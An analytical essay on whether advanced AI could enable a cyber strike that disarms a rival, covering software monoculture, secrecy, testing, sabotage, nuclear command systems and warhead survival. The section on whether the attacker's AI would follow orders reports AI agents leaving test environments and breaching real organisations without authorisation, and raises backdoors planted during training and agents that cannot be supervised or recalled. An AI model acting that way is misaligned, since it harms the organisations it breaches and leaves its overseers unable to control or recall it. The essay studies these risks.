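People who describe a disarming cyber strike tend not to explain how one attack would reach every target. In Mitre's example to the Senate, the strike disables cyber retaliation "completely", but he never says that the targets share software or gives another reason why the attacker could get into all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say what a country's power stations, ports and banks have in common that would let one cyberweapon destroy them all. Neither Aschenbrenner's sentence about hacking that shuts down whole militaries nor the fictional officials' question in *AI 2027* includes a mechanism.

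None of these four states or defends the premise where it makes the claim. The arguments for the premise come from computer security, where people have worried about monoculture for more than twenty years, mostly about worms spreading through office computers.

### The case for a monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which explains the risk of shared software, was published when Windows had, by one estimate, over 97 per cent of its market. It distinguishes two ways of surviving a failure. The first, keeping spare copies, works against random faults. If two generators each break down one day in 100 for unrelated reasons, both will be down together about one day in 10,000. But a spare computer with the same flaw falls to the same attack, so it gives no protection. The remedy is the second way, using different kinds of computer, as a farmer plants more than one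 crop in case of blight.

The trade association that published the paper had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case, but it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The worms of the time support the paper's main point. Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because, as Geer and colleagues explain, nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. Nimda could use any of five flaws, so an owner who had fixed four was still exposed. Slammer used a flaw whose patch was already six months old. Some of the owners slowest to patch run critical infrastructure, and they won't install anything casually because reliability matters so much.

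Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. That would limit a worm that can infect only one system to half the machines, which is good protection against an accident or a careless criminal. It would do much less against a disarming attacker with patience and good AI, who could prepare a way into each system. In the table, going from one group to two lowers the attacker's chance of total success only from 99 to 98 per cent.

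Counting products can also overstate how diverse a country's software is, because different programs often contain the same parts. Lohn gives the examples of Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep records of their activity, and Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private information on a great many web servers. Two armed services could buy competing products and still get the same faulty component. But a shared flaw doesn't always let an attacker shut systems down. Heartbleed was very useful for stealing information, but reading a server's memory doesn't stop the server from running.

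### The CrowdStrike failure

The best-measured case of many machines failing at once was an accident. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *PIR Executive Summary* (2024) explains that a defect in the update crashed Windows machines that ran a recent version of Falcon and were online between then and 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that this affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. An estimate quoted in CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* put the losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, at over $5 billion.

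The CrowdStrike outage showed that one piece of shared software can bring down millions of machines within 78 minutes. The update could reach them all without separate break-ins because their owners had already given CrowdStrike permission to change what ran on them. An attacker who secretly took over a similar update service would gain that permission and could use it to do worse damage than a crash, such as erasing the machines' disks.

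The failure is much less encouraging for an attacker who needs to hit everything. It did not affect Macs, Linux machines, Windows machines with an older version of Falcon or none, or any machine that was offline. Rivals of the United States are also unlikely to let an American company update their most important systems, though they presumably let trusted suppliers of their own do so.

Many machines were back within hours, but others took days. Over 97 per cent of Falcon installations on Windows were online five days later, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) gives about 99 per cent after ten days, within about a percentage point of normal. These percentages include installations that never crashed, so they make the recovery look faster than it was. If the update had crashed a tenth of all installations, for example, up to 30 per cent of the crashed machines would still have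 been down when 97 per cent of installations were online. The machines' owners also had help from CrowdStrike and hundreds of Microsoft engineers. A victim in wartime might have no such help, but it might have rehearsed recovering from such an attack.

### Why military systems may be less alike

Geer and colleagues exempted military computers, the ones that matter most for a disarming strike, from their theory of software monoculture. They put these computers in a separate class of unique and indispensable targets, which a society can identify and surround with skilled people. In 2003, they thought that advanced countries had largely done this already, but they offered no evidence for it.

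Armed forces buy equipment over decades from many suppliers. A radar from the 1980s, a ship's engine controls and a new logistics server may have no software in common, in which case an exploit for one would not work on the others. Armed forces also use a lot of ordinary office software, so widespread reliance on the same software is more plausible in their supply and administration than in their weapons.

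Machines with the same program can still differ in ways that affect whether an attack works. One base may have turned off the faulty feature, and another may still run a version that predates the flaw. Software makers also add some variety on purpose. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported Microsoft's March 2006 announcement that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make it harder for viruses and worms to attack. Such techniques shuffle the positions of a program's parts in memory, so an exploit written for one layout often just crashes a machine with another. This is a real obstacle to a spy who wants to stay inside the machine, but less of one to an attacker who only wants the machine to stop, because a crash does that at least until the machine restarts.

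China and Russia have for years pressed their state bodies to replace foreign software, and each has its own operating system for government and military use, Kylin in China and Astra Linux in Russia. This makes a stock of Windows flaws less useful against them, but it may not make the computers within each government any less alike. A government that moves every ministry and headquarters from Windows to one national system still relies on a single operating system, and its software is probably most diverse halfway through the change. Both national systems also build on Linux, whose code is public and can be studied by attackers.

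Replacement has another effect that could favour the attacker. When both sides use Windows, a state that keeps a Windows flaw secret leaves its own offices exposed, but if it reports the flaw, Microsoft will fix it for the rival as well. If a flaw exists only in the rival's national system, the attacker can keep it secret for years at no risk to itself.

### Does AI make software more alike?

If a few AI systems write much of the world's code, they might repeat the same mistakes in otherwise unrelated programs. Lohn points out that programmers already copy faulty examples from popular instruction websites, and that an AI can learn the same faults there. If that AI then writes a larger share of all code than any person could, it will spread those faults to more places. An attacker who knew which mistakes the AI tends to make could search for them everywhere.

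He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. AI may copy code less exactly than people, who often paste it unchanged. Developers can also ask an AI for a different design each time, which would be hard to arrange among thousands of human programmers. In principle, a navy could have its AI write a different version of a program for every depot, though someone would then have to test and maintain them all. These arguments aren't backed by measurements and don't settle which effect is larger.

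### A separate flaw for every system

The best reply is that a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need its targets to share software, because it could find a separate flaw in each of the 100 systems. Older automated attacks treated every target alike. A typical ransomware worm encrypts whatever it reaches, perhaps with a few simple rules about which targets to skip. Lohn thinks reliable AI agents could adapt to each target, and even choose what to do inside an air-gapped network after seeing what was there. He adds that AI could supply expertise in specialised equipment that few people understand, which would help attackers more than defenders, who already know their own systems. If so, unusual software or equipment protects a system less than it used to.

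But the AI would have to be extremely reliable. For an attacker to have a 99 per cent chance of disabling 100 independent systems, the failure rate against each can be no more than about one in 10,000. Even if the AI finds a usable flaw in every system, the chance of total success is back to 37 per cent if the rest of the operation works 99 per cent of the time against each.

In the AI Security Institute's tests of May 2026, the best model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. At that rate, it would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of taking over all ten of ten such networks with one attempt at each. Five independent attempts at each would raise the chance to 90 per cent, but real defenders who notice an attempt will change something before the next one.

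An attacker could also prepare several ways into each system. If four independent routes each work 90 per cent of the time, all four fail only once in 10,000 attempts, which is the reliability required. Many AI agents could in principle achieve this without shared software by preparing 400 routes into 100 systems. But the calculation holds only if the routes fail independently. If all four routes into a command post run through the same cable, an officer can close them all by unplugging it.

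Assuming independence could also understate the attacker's chances. The same AI would be attacking every system, and the same government bought and guards them all, so the outcomes could be correlated even if the systems shared no code. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker's AI is so far ahead that it fails against any one system only once in 10,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it is not good enough. The chance of disabling all 100 is then about 89 per cent. This is the most favourable version of the argument without shared software, but it replaces the monoculture premise with a much stronger claim about the capability gap, and the attacker would need to know beforehand which case it was in.

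## Could the strike be prepared in secret and still be trusted to work?

An attacker has to study the rival's systems closely to find out whether its plan will work, and the more closely it looks, the more likely the rival is to notice. How serious this problem is depends on what the attacker has to hide.

### Capability, access and timing

An attacker might hide how good its AI is, that it already has access to the rival's systems, or that it is about to strike. Booth and Reddie (2026) write in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that states often can't tell what an adversary's hackers are capable of, where they have left malicious code, or whether an intrusion is meant for spying, coercion or an imminent attack.

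Some of these secrets would help a rival more than others. A rival that learns only about the AI knows it should search its networks, but not where to look. If it finds an implant, it can remove that implant and search for similar ones. A rival that learns a strike is coming can send submarines to sea and disconnect networks, even if it has never found an implant.

Most of the strike texts don't specify which secrets they assume. Mitre's wonder weapon emerges suddenly, which suggests the rival doesn't know about the capability. In *AI 2027*, China has stolen the American AI and knows roughly what it can do, so only the attacker's access to Chinese systems and the timing of the strike could come as a surprise. Rendall and colleagues are the clearest, since they describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing its systems are compromised. Aschenbrenner doesn't mention secrecy in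 his sentence about hacking that shuts down whole militaries. His argument might not need secrecy if the capability gap were large enough, because even a victim with full warning could lose.

If the gap is smaller, an attacker most needs to keep its access secret. Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues in Lawfare that a victim who discovers an intrusion can neutralise it fairly easily by cancelling passwords, patching flaws and removing the malicious code. General Keith Alexander's account of a 2008 American case, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026), supports him. Alexander, who was praising his own agency's work, said that a five-person team found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified Defense Department system and that it took 42 hours to contain and patch the breach. The case shows that an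 intruder can get into a classified military network but can lose its access within two days.

Some victims recover more slowly. The Cipher Brief's *America Is Digitally Fragile*, an opinion article, describes how the Chinese intruders Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon gained lasting access to American water, energy, telecommunications and port systems. Much of that access has been extremely hard to remove, even though the Americans know about it. But many separate companies run those systems, and a single military network with a skilled team is probably easier to clean.

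A large operation is also harder to hide than a small one. Suppose a rival has a one in 1,000 chance each month of finding any particular implant. If an attacker leaves 100 implants in place for six months, the chance that the rival finds none is about 55 per cent. With 1,000 implants, it falls to about 0.2 per cent. If the attacker needed those 1,000 implants for only one month, it would be 37 per cent. A single discovery may not ruin the plan if the implants have nothing in common.

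### Tests that could reveal the plan

An attacker can safely test an exploit on its own copy of the rival's software. But to check that an implant in the real network still works, the attacker has to contact it, and the rival may notice the message. To see the implant's effect, the attacker has to switch off part of the network. Even then, a brief failure at one relay station doesn't show what the rival's officers would do if every relay failed at once.

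Testing enough to be confident in the strike would make discovery very likely. To be 95 per cent sure that a method works at least 99 times in 100, an attacker needs 299 successful tests in a row. If the rival has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each test, it has about a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one of them.

A test on a nuclear network could also start a war by accident. Officers who lose contact with a missile base can't easily tell whether they are seeing a fault, a test or the first minutes of an attack. Their government might put its forces on alert or, in a severe crisis, launch its missiles while it still could, which is what the strike was meant to prevent.

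An attacker who doesn't test a strike has to predict its effects, which Sulmeyer thinks attackers have struggled to do. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) gives the example of Nitro Zeus, an American plan to shut down Iran's air defences, communications and power grid. The United States never carried it out, so nobody can know how much would have worked. Even a completed operation can leave doubt about what worked. Israel lost no aircraft when it bombed targets in Syria in Operation Orchard, but analysts still disagree about whether it hacked the Syrian air defences or overpowered them with ordinary electronic warfare.

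### Maschmeyer's trade-off

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer offers a general theory of why cyber operations disappoint, which is that an attacker has to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces effects after it starts. Intensity is how severe those effects are for each target and how many targets they reach. Control covers both the systems the attacker has broken into and the effects it produces through them. Improving one of the three tends to worsen the other two.

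The trade-off arises because a cyberattack works through the victim's own systems, and the attacker has to stay hidden while learning to manipulate them. Suppose a team has six months to prepare attacks on a navy's supply depots. It could study three depots thoroughly or thirty superficially, but with thirty it would know less about what its implants might do at each one. Maschmeyer points out that bombs, by contrast, have the same destructive power even if the enemy knows they are coming.

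He tested the theory on five major Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, using interviews, leaked documents and forensic reports. He expected the constraints to be least likely to apply there, because Russia was a leading cyber power facing a much weaker opponent over many years, but he found that they did apply. This is good evidence about skilled human hackers, but five operations by one state can't establish a limit for every future attacker.

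A disarming strike has to be ready before the attacker's lead runs out and disable nearly everything that matters, and at the same time the attacker has to know that it will work. Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent, and that they best suit "long-term, low-stakes competition". If he is right, a disarming strike is among the uses they suit least.

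Healey (2022) objected that this verdict of limited usefulness ignores several factors. According to Maschmeyer's reply, these include attacks that hit many targets at once, new technology such as AI, and the possibility that states have not yet been willing to attempt higher-stakes operations. Maschmeyer answers that larger attacks carry a greater risk of losing control, and asks what a state would gain by, for example, shutting down the internet. The question is a good one for an internet shutdown, but a state would plainly gain a great deal by disarming its rival.

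His answer about control is stronger. Mike Rogers, who led the National Security Agency and Cyber Command from 2014 to 2018, spoke at the same event as Alexander. He recalled early doubts about whether the United States could keep cyber operations from spilling into civilian infrastructure or compromising intelligence sources. Those doubts remained when his successor, Paul Nakasone, took over.

Some of the slowness may come from bureaucracy. An article in War on the Rocks also says that Cyber Command gives up speed for control and intensity, but attributes this to an organisation built on the patient habits of an intelligence agency. As a result, operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. Nakasone recalled that in 2018 the United States lacked the policies and legal authorities for offensive operations at scale. A government could fix this without AI, though hurrying the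 approvals would leave less time to catch mistakes.

Maschmeyer expects the trade-off to persist even with AI, because it comes from secretly exploiting someone else's system, but he allows that technology could change how much an attacker has to give up. He describes the trade-off as holding "under a given set of conditions", which much better AI would change. An attacker might become faster, reach more targets and have more control than any attacker today, while still having to give up some of one to get more of another. A disarming strike could therefore be possible even if the theory is correct, as long as the new limits were high enough.

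### Simulating the strike

The most promising way around the testing problem is to have a much stronger AI simulate the rival's systems. It could read stolen manuals and source code, build a copy of the network, and rehearse the strike on the copy without sending any messages to the real network.

The simulation requires far more information than testing exploits on a copied program, because it has to include how technicians have configured each machine and which undocumented repairs they made. If a base has an old radio that doesn't appear in any stolen document, the simulation will leave it out however intelligent the AI is. The AI might guess that such radios are common, but not which bases have a working one.

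Running the simulation more often doesn't solve this. Suppose it predicts success 99.9 per cent of the time, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it omits something that would make the strike fail. The real chance of success is then about 90 per cent, whether the AI runs a thousand rehearsals or a billion. To reduce the 10 per cent, the attacker has to learn more about the real target, and spying on it risks discovery again.

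Simulation can still improve a plan. *Red Kraken*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that trained AI agents could play out alternative Chinese, Russian and Iranian cyber campaigns to expose assumptions. Planners might then learn that their plan depends on a doubtful assumption, but they still wouldn't know whether it is true.

### The theory of mutual sabotage

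A rival might also act before the attacker has anything to test. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could use cyberattacks to spoil the AI's training, or even physically strike data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They think such sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

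MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time to stop it, so the paper recommends making data centres more transparent. This seems to conflict with its example of a cyberweapon that destroys infrastructure "suddenly". The two are compatible if rivals can see the AI project but not the access it has gained to their networks. But a rival that waits for evidence of intrusions may then wait too long. To be sure of acting in time, it would have to attack on the basis of what the AI could do, and an AI that is very good at finding flaws in military software may look much like one that a company is building to repair commercial software.

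Secrecy is also a problem for a saboteur using a cyberattack, who needs hidden access and can't fully test the plan. But unlike a disarming attacker, the saboteur only has to cause a delay, and can try again or use missiles if the first attempt fails.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS divides MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims are true. The figures are one analyst's judgements, but they show that someone can think each claim is more likely than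 not and still doubt that all three are true.

A six-month delay would erase the American lead in 2026, by most estimates of its size, if China's own AI development continued. But Delaney notes that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own.

Delaney thinks China would probably notice a takeoff, or rise to superintelligence, in time if it lasted months to years. This is a problem for a covert attacker that needs months to place implants, because its rival can see the attacker's AI advancing during that time.

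But China might see the project and not act. According to Delaney, influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, and spies can report what an AI does today more easily than what it will make possible. There is also no obvious point to intervene, since the United States could expand its data centres and training runs gradually. He argues that good verification would make an agreement more stable by showing each side that the other wasn't secretly racing. However, such checks on AI development would not reveal implants.

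### What players chose in a RAND exercise

RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026 to study how officials might react to a sudden AI advance. One of the five scenarios used, Cyber Surprise, is close to the situation that MAIM describes.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions of a wargame in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's national security advisers. In the game, the advisers learn that China has an AI called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the flaws they rely on disappear. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China, but the attacker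 could also be a third party or an AI that has escaped its operators' control.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese AI or to use the remaining American access before it disappeared. Others suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the AI. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They had very little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do, or even how advanced comparable American systems were.

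The exercise gives some support to MAIM's claim that states would consider sabotage. It also shows why that might not be stabilising, since the players were willing to escalate against a country that might not have attacked them. However, they were responding to attacks as well as to a new AI, and they did not have to live with the consequences of their decisions. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found a similar pattern in an earlier exercise, Two Moonshots. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

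In Cyber Surprise, the first sign of the Chinese AI is that China's software gets harder to hack. A real state that used its AI to repair its own networks might reveal the capability in the same way. To keep the capability secret, the state would have to make repairs slowly or leave known flaws in place, which would leave it exposed to the rival it planned to attack.

### Would the attacker's AI follow orders?

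A secret strike could also fail if the AI preparing it did something its operators hadn't ordered. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents broke into real organisations without authorisation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the best-known one, in which AI left its test environment and entered the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack.

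The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A government in OpenAI's position could have its plan exposed before it knew anything had gone wrong.

Other intrusions seem to have gone unrecognised for longer. On 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. This suggests that AI intrusions can escape notice for months, though the victims or the company may have noticed the breaches before they were disclosed. The misconfiguration also makes it unclear how far the models disobeyed, since they may have followed their instructions against the wrong targets.

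None of these cases involved a nuclear network or agents that a state had trained to stay hidden, so they are weak evidence about how a real strike would go. There is also evidence that AI can help a hostile operator. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of a large spying campaign that AI ran almost entirely by itself.

Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that some experts think well-established security measures and policy choices are largely enough for companies to keep such risks under control. Those measures are easiest to apply on the operator's own network. The attacker can supervise an agent inside a rival's network only through messages that the rival might intercept, and an agent behind an air gap may not be able to receive any. The attacker can supervise its agents closely and risk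 exposing them, or let them act alone and perhaps be unable to call them off.

A rival could make the attacker trust its own AI even less. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into American AI during training, or just claim to have done it. The United States might then be unwilling to use that AI for sensitive military work, and it would have to take the claim seriously even if its engineers found nothing.

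## Would disabling software prevent retaliation?

Even if the attacker's AI followed its orders, and the attacker used hidden access to most of a rival's military networks to disable thousands of computers at once, the rival might still be able to retaliate. That would depend on what it used, because hackers, armies and nuclear forces rely on software to very different degrees.

### Cyber and conventional retaliation

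A strike that wiped every computer in a cyber command would destroy exploits, stolen passwords and notes on targets that may have taken years to collect. But the hackers could start again on new laptops, and the implants they had already left in the attacker's networks would survive. The victim might have programmed some of these implants to act if they stopped receiving a regular signal from home, in which case disabling the cyber command would set them off. The attacker can stop them only by finding them in its own networks first. Much better AI could help a lot with that, but then the attacker would be preventing retaliation mostly by defending its own networks, and the attack on the victim's computers would add fairly little.

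Conventional forces are easier to disarm because an attacker gains a lot even from partial success. An army that can't route fuel and ammunition or share radar pictures will fight badly. But a conventional war can last for weeks or years. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* claims that hacking could shut down whole armed forces but doesn't say how long this would last. After the CrowdStrike failure, owners had most of their machines running again within days. Soldiers without a network can still use the weapons, maps and fuel they have. To turn a few days of confusion into a defeat, the attacker would need troops, aircraft or missiles ready to exploit it.

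A nuclear-armed victim would still have its nuclear weapons, its most powerful means of retaliation. As Goldstein and Salib argue, these might not help it in a distant conflict, such as one over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but they would still discourage an invasion. To leave the victim defenceless, the attacker would also have to stop its nuclear forces.

### What a nuclear launch requires

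A cyberattack would prevent nuclear retaliation only if it interrupted at least one of four stages and the victim found no way around the interruption.

| Stage | What it relies on | What a cyberattack might do | How the victim might still manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites, radars and sensors that detect nuclear explosions | Blank the screens or show false data | Wait for explosions before responding |
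| Decision | Leaders, advisers and command centres | Cut leaders off or make them doubt their information | Pass authority to a deputy or a military commander |
| Transmission | Radio, satellites, cables and aircraft | Block or corrupt launch orders | Use another channel, or orders issued in advance |
| Launch | Crews, missiles, submarines and bombers | Disable computers that prepare or guide a weapon | Use a different type of weapon |

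Speed matters most to a state that plans to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's weapons land. Pimpale points out that every stage then has to finish within the roughly 30 minutes a land-based missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A long enough delay at any stage makes the plan fail. A state willing to wait is much less vulnerable to such delays. In 1997 a senior American official said US policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating, and Pimpale thinks this is very likely still the policy for land-based missiles.

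Hacking the warning system can help an attacker who has also launched nuclear missiles, because a victim that doesn't detect them may lose weapons it could otherwise have launched in time. If the attack consists only of code, the victim doesn't lose this chance, because there are no missiles to detect.

Launch orders are a more promising target. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, while the Modern War Institute puts the number at over 250, presumably because the two counts define a system differently. An attacker has to cut every working route between someone authorized to order a launch and a crew that can carry it out. This doesn't require disabling every system, since many only provide warning or help with planning.

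Pimpale describes physically different routes for sending nuclear orders: buried cables to missile silos, communications satellites, long-distance radio, and very low-frequency radio that can reach submarines near the surface. The United States relies on this last kind for its submarines, with aircraft as a backup for the transmitters on land. He concludes that an attacker could delay retaliation by submarines but would struggle to cut off silos that have plenty of cables. Even silos might be vulnerable today, because no country is known to have a deeply buried cable network just for nuclear orders, though building one would be cheap. However, most of the methods he describes are physical, such as bombing transmitters, jamming radio signals and destroying satellites. They are evidence that the routes are vulnerable in a war, but not that hacking could disable them.

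Pimpale argues that nuclear command systems could be hacked because they use a lot of old software, which almost certainly contains flaws. Many of the systems are behind air gaps, but he notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm built to cripple Iran's nuclear programme, spread to computers behind one. Crossing an air gap isn't enough to disarm a state, though. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, thought that Israel's assassinations of scientists had delayed the Iranian programme more than cyberattacks had.

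Old equipment can protect against a cyber strike if it contains little or no software. Goldstein and Salib point out that the first nuclear weapons had no computing equipment, and that missiles can work with technology from the 1950s. Winter-Levy adds that states run their backup systems on different frequencies and software, if those systems use digital technology at all. Some of these systems might have no software to attack.

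### If the orders never arrive

Some nuclear forces can retaliate without a new order from the capital. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may include an instruction to retaliate. Russia has Perimeter, a Cold War system also known as Dead Hand. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says it would retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national command. Pimpale thinks it only transfers the decision to officers in a bunker, citing a retired Soviet general who said that planners briefly considered full automation but thought it too likely to start a war by accident. Pimpale's version seems better supported. It also gives the attacker a slightly better chance of preventing retaliation, because the officers need working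 links to the missiles.

Both arrangements assume a nuclear attack, so they don't fit a purely cyber strike well. A British commander who loses contact with London but can tell that the country is intact has no reason to open the letter. But the prime minister would still be alive and could send an order by any route that still works, or by messenger to a submarine in port. The attacker could try to kill the leaders, but using a nuclear weapon to do so would create the situation that Britain and Russia prepared for.

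A handover would take time, and the attacker might exploit the delay. Pimpale's estimates of the delay range from about ten minutes to more than half an hour, probably because governments have disclosed little about the process.

### How long the outage has to last

An attacker who disables the launch network without destroying any weapons has to keep it disabled to prevent retaliation. Missile submarines can stay submerged for months, so they could still retaliate if the network were restored a week later.

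Suppose a country has ten separate routes for launch orders and a cyberattack disables all ten at the same moment. Technicians take an average of 24 hours to restore each one, and a repair is equally likely to succeed at any time. If the repairs are independent, the attacker's advantage disappears quickly:

| Time after the attack | Chance that no route works |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
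| 6 hours | 8% |
| 24 hours | Under 0.01% |

Each repair takes a day on average, but the victim needs only one of the ten routes to work, and the first is restored after an average of 2.4 hours. A better attack would make repairs slower, perhaps by damaging equipment or reinfecting machines. If each route took an average of ten days to restore, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none worked after a day, but the victim would still be disarmed only temporarily.

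The effects also have to start together. If one route fails ten minutes before the others, officers can use the rest to raise the alert. Submarines then leave port and mobile launchers leave their garrisons, so the victim has more weapons to use once the network is restored.

A cyberattack that lasted only minutes could still be very dangerous as part of a larger attack, because missiles can land in that time. Winter-Levy conceded this to 80,000 Hours, saying that a cyberattack potentially "buys time" by delaying the response while the attacker tracks down the victim's submarines and mobile launchers.

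### How many warheads would survive?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani still think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, mainly because an attacker would have to neutralize submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command posts almost simultaneously, with almost no room for error. AI could help find the mobile weapons by combining data from many sensors. But submarines are quiet and have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. On land, defenders can hang netting over roads or build decoy launchers, neither of which requires advanced AI.

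They are less confident about a world in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, because AI might then outpace these countermeasures. In a partial precedent from the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time, though they say it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

In her summary of the interview, Rodriguez writes that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. "95 per cent effective" could mean that the strike destroys 95 per cent of the weapons, or that it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would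 leave about 30 in either year. Winter-Levy used 90 per cent in the interview itself, which would leave about 60.

| Arsenal, January 2026 | Warheads | 1% survive | 5% survive | 10% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, total | 620 | 6 | 31 | 62 |
| Russia, military stockpile | 4,400 | 44 | 220 | 440 |

If the strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying every Chinese warhead, an average of 31 would again survive. The attacker would most likely escape retaliation, but otherwise might face the whole arsenal. A cyberattack on shared command links would be closer to this case.

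Interceptors would stop some of the surviving warheads. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If China fired 31 missiles with one warhead each and no decoys, and the United States used all 44 interceptors, about 11 warheads would still get through. The interceptors would make little difference against 220 Russian warheads.

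China's warhead total may also overstate what it could launch quickly. Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps as many as 34 of its warheads were deployed in January 2026, and that China normally stores the vast majority separately from their launchers. Five per cent of 34 is fewer than two. A stored warhead that survived would still be a threat, but crews would have to mount it on a surviving missile, possibly while under attack.

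### What would leaders accept?

Experts disagree about whether destroying most of an arsenal would be worthwhile. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that many academics consider it nearly pointless, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating. The other view, damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think the ability to limit damage makes American threats more believable. Rodriguez found it persuasive that an attack with five weapons is very different from one with 300.

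Both views can be right. A government might be glad to reduce the damage in a war it could not avoid, yet refuse to start a war in which it would lose two cities. An attacker planning a surprise strike would be choosing to start a war. It is also assumed to be ahead in AI, so it has less to fear from waiting than its rival does.

The calculation changes if leaders expect to lose their lead. Suppose they think that domination by a rival would be a quarter as bad as nuclear retaliation, and that a strike has a 5 per cent chance of failing. The strike looks like the smaller risk if they put the chance of domination above 20 per cent. But they can't test the strike, and the real chance of failure might be 20 per cent, which would raise the threshold to 80 per cent. Winter-Levy points out that leaders know what a nuclear war looks like, but have little idea how bad it would be to lose an AI race.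 That would probably make them more cautious about striking, though frightened leaders might imagine the worst.

Leaders might also be more willing to strike if fewer people would die. Pimpale thinks more accurate nuclear weapons might reduce civilian deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one of the objections to a nuclear first strike that a cyber strike largely avoids.

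### A surprise attack in peacetime

The argument for a disarming strike is much stronger if the attacker combines several methods. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner combines sensors, sabotage drones and missile defence, so none of them has to be perfect. If the first attack destroyed 95 per cent of China's 620 warheads, 31 would remain, and without missile defence all of them might get through. If missile defence had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 27 per cent.

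Aschenbrenner takes the 99 per cent figure from Israel's defence, with American and allied help, against about 300 Iranian missiles. Winter-Levy thinks protecting the whole United States from Russia or China would be vastly harder. He mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a defence that stopped 99 per cent of warheads would probably let through two of Russia's 220 surviving ones.

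Pimpale makes the argument in more detail. He says the best time to attack is in peacetime and without warning, when nearly all of a rival's weapons are at known places, such as silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, and only a few submarines are hidden at sea. The attacker's submarines could approach the coast and hit even the most distant inland targets within about ten minutes. He draws on a 2006 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who thought Russia's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond. Hacking, jamming and an attack on the leaders could all slow their response further.

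The plan requires a lot of hardware. Lieber and Press estimated that an attack on Russia's fixed targets would need 2,890 nuclear warheads. Pimpale adds satellites and underwater drones to find the submarines, thousands of ground-based interceptors, and about 100,000 interceptors in space. He thinks AI could make this affordable by automating much of the design and engineering. Cyberattack has a minor role, and he calls it the hardest part to guarantee. He says delaying a launch on warning is necessary but not sufficient, because the attacker must still find the surviving weapons and intercept any that are launched.

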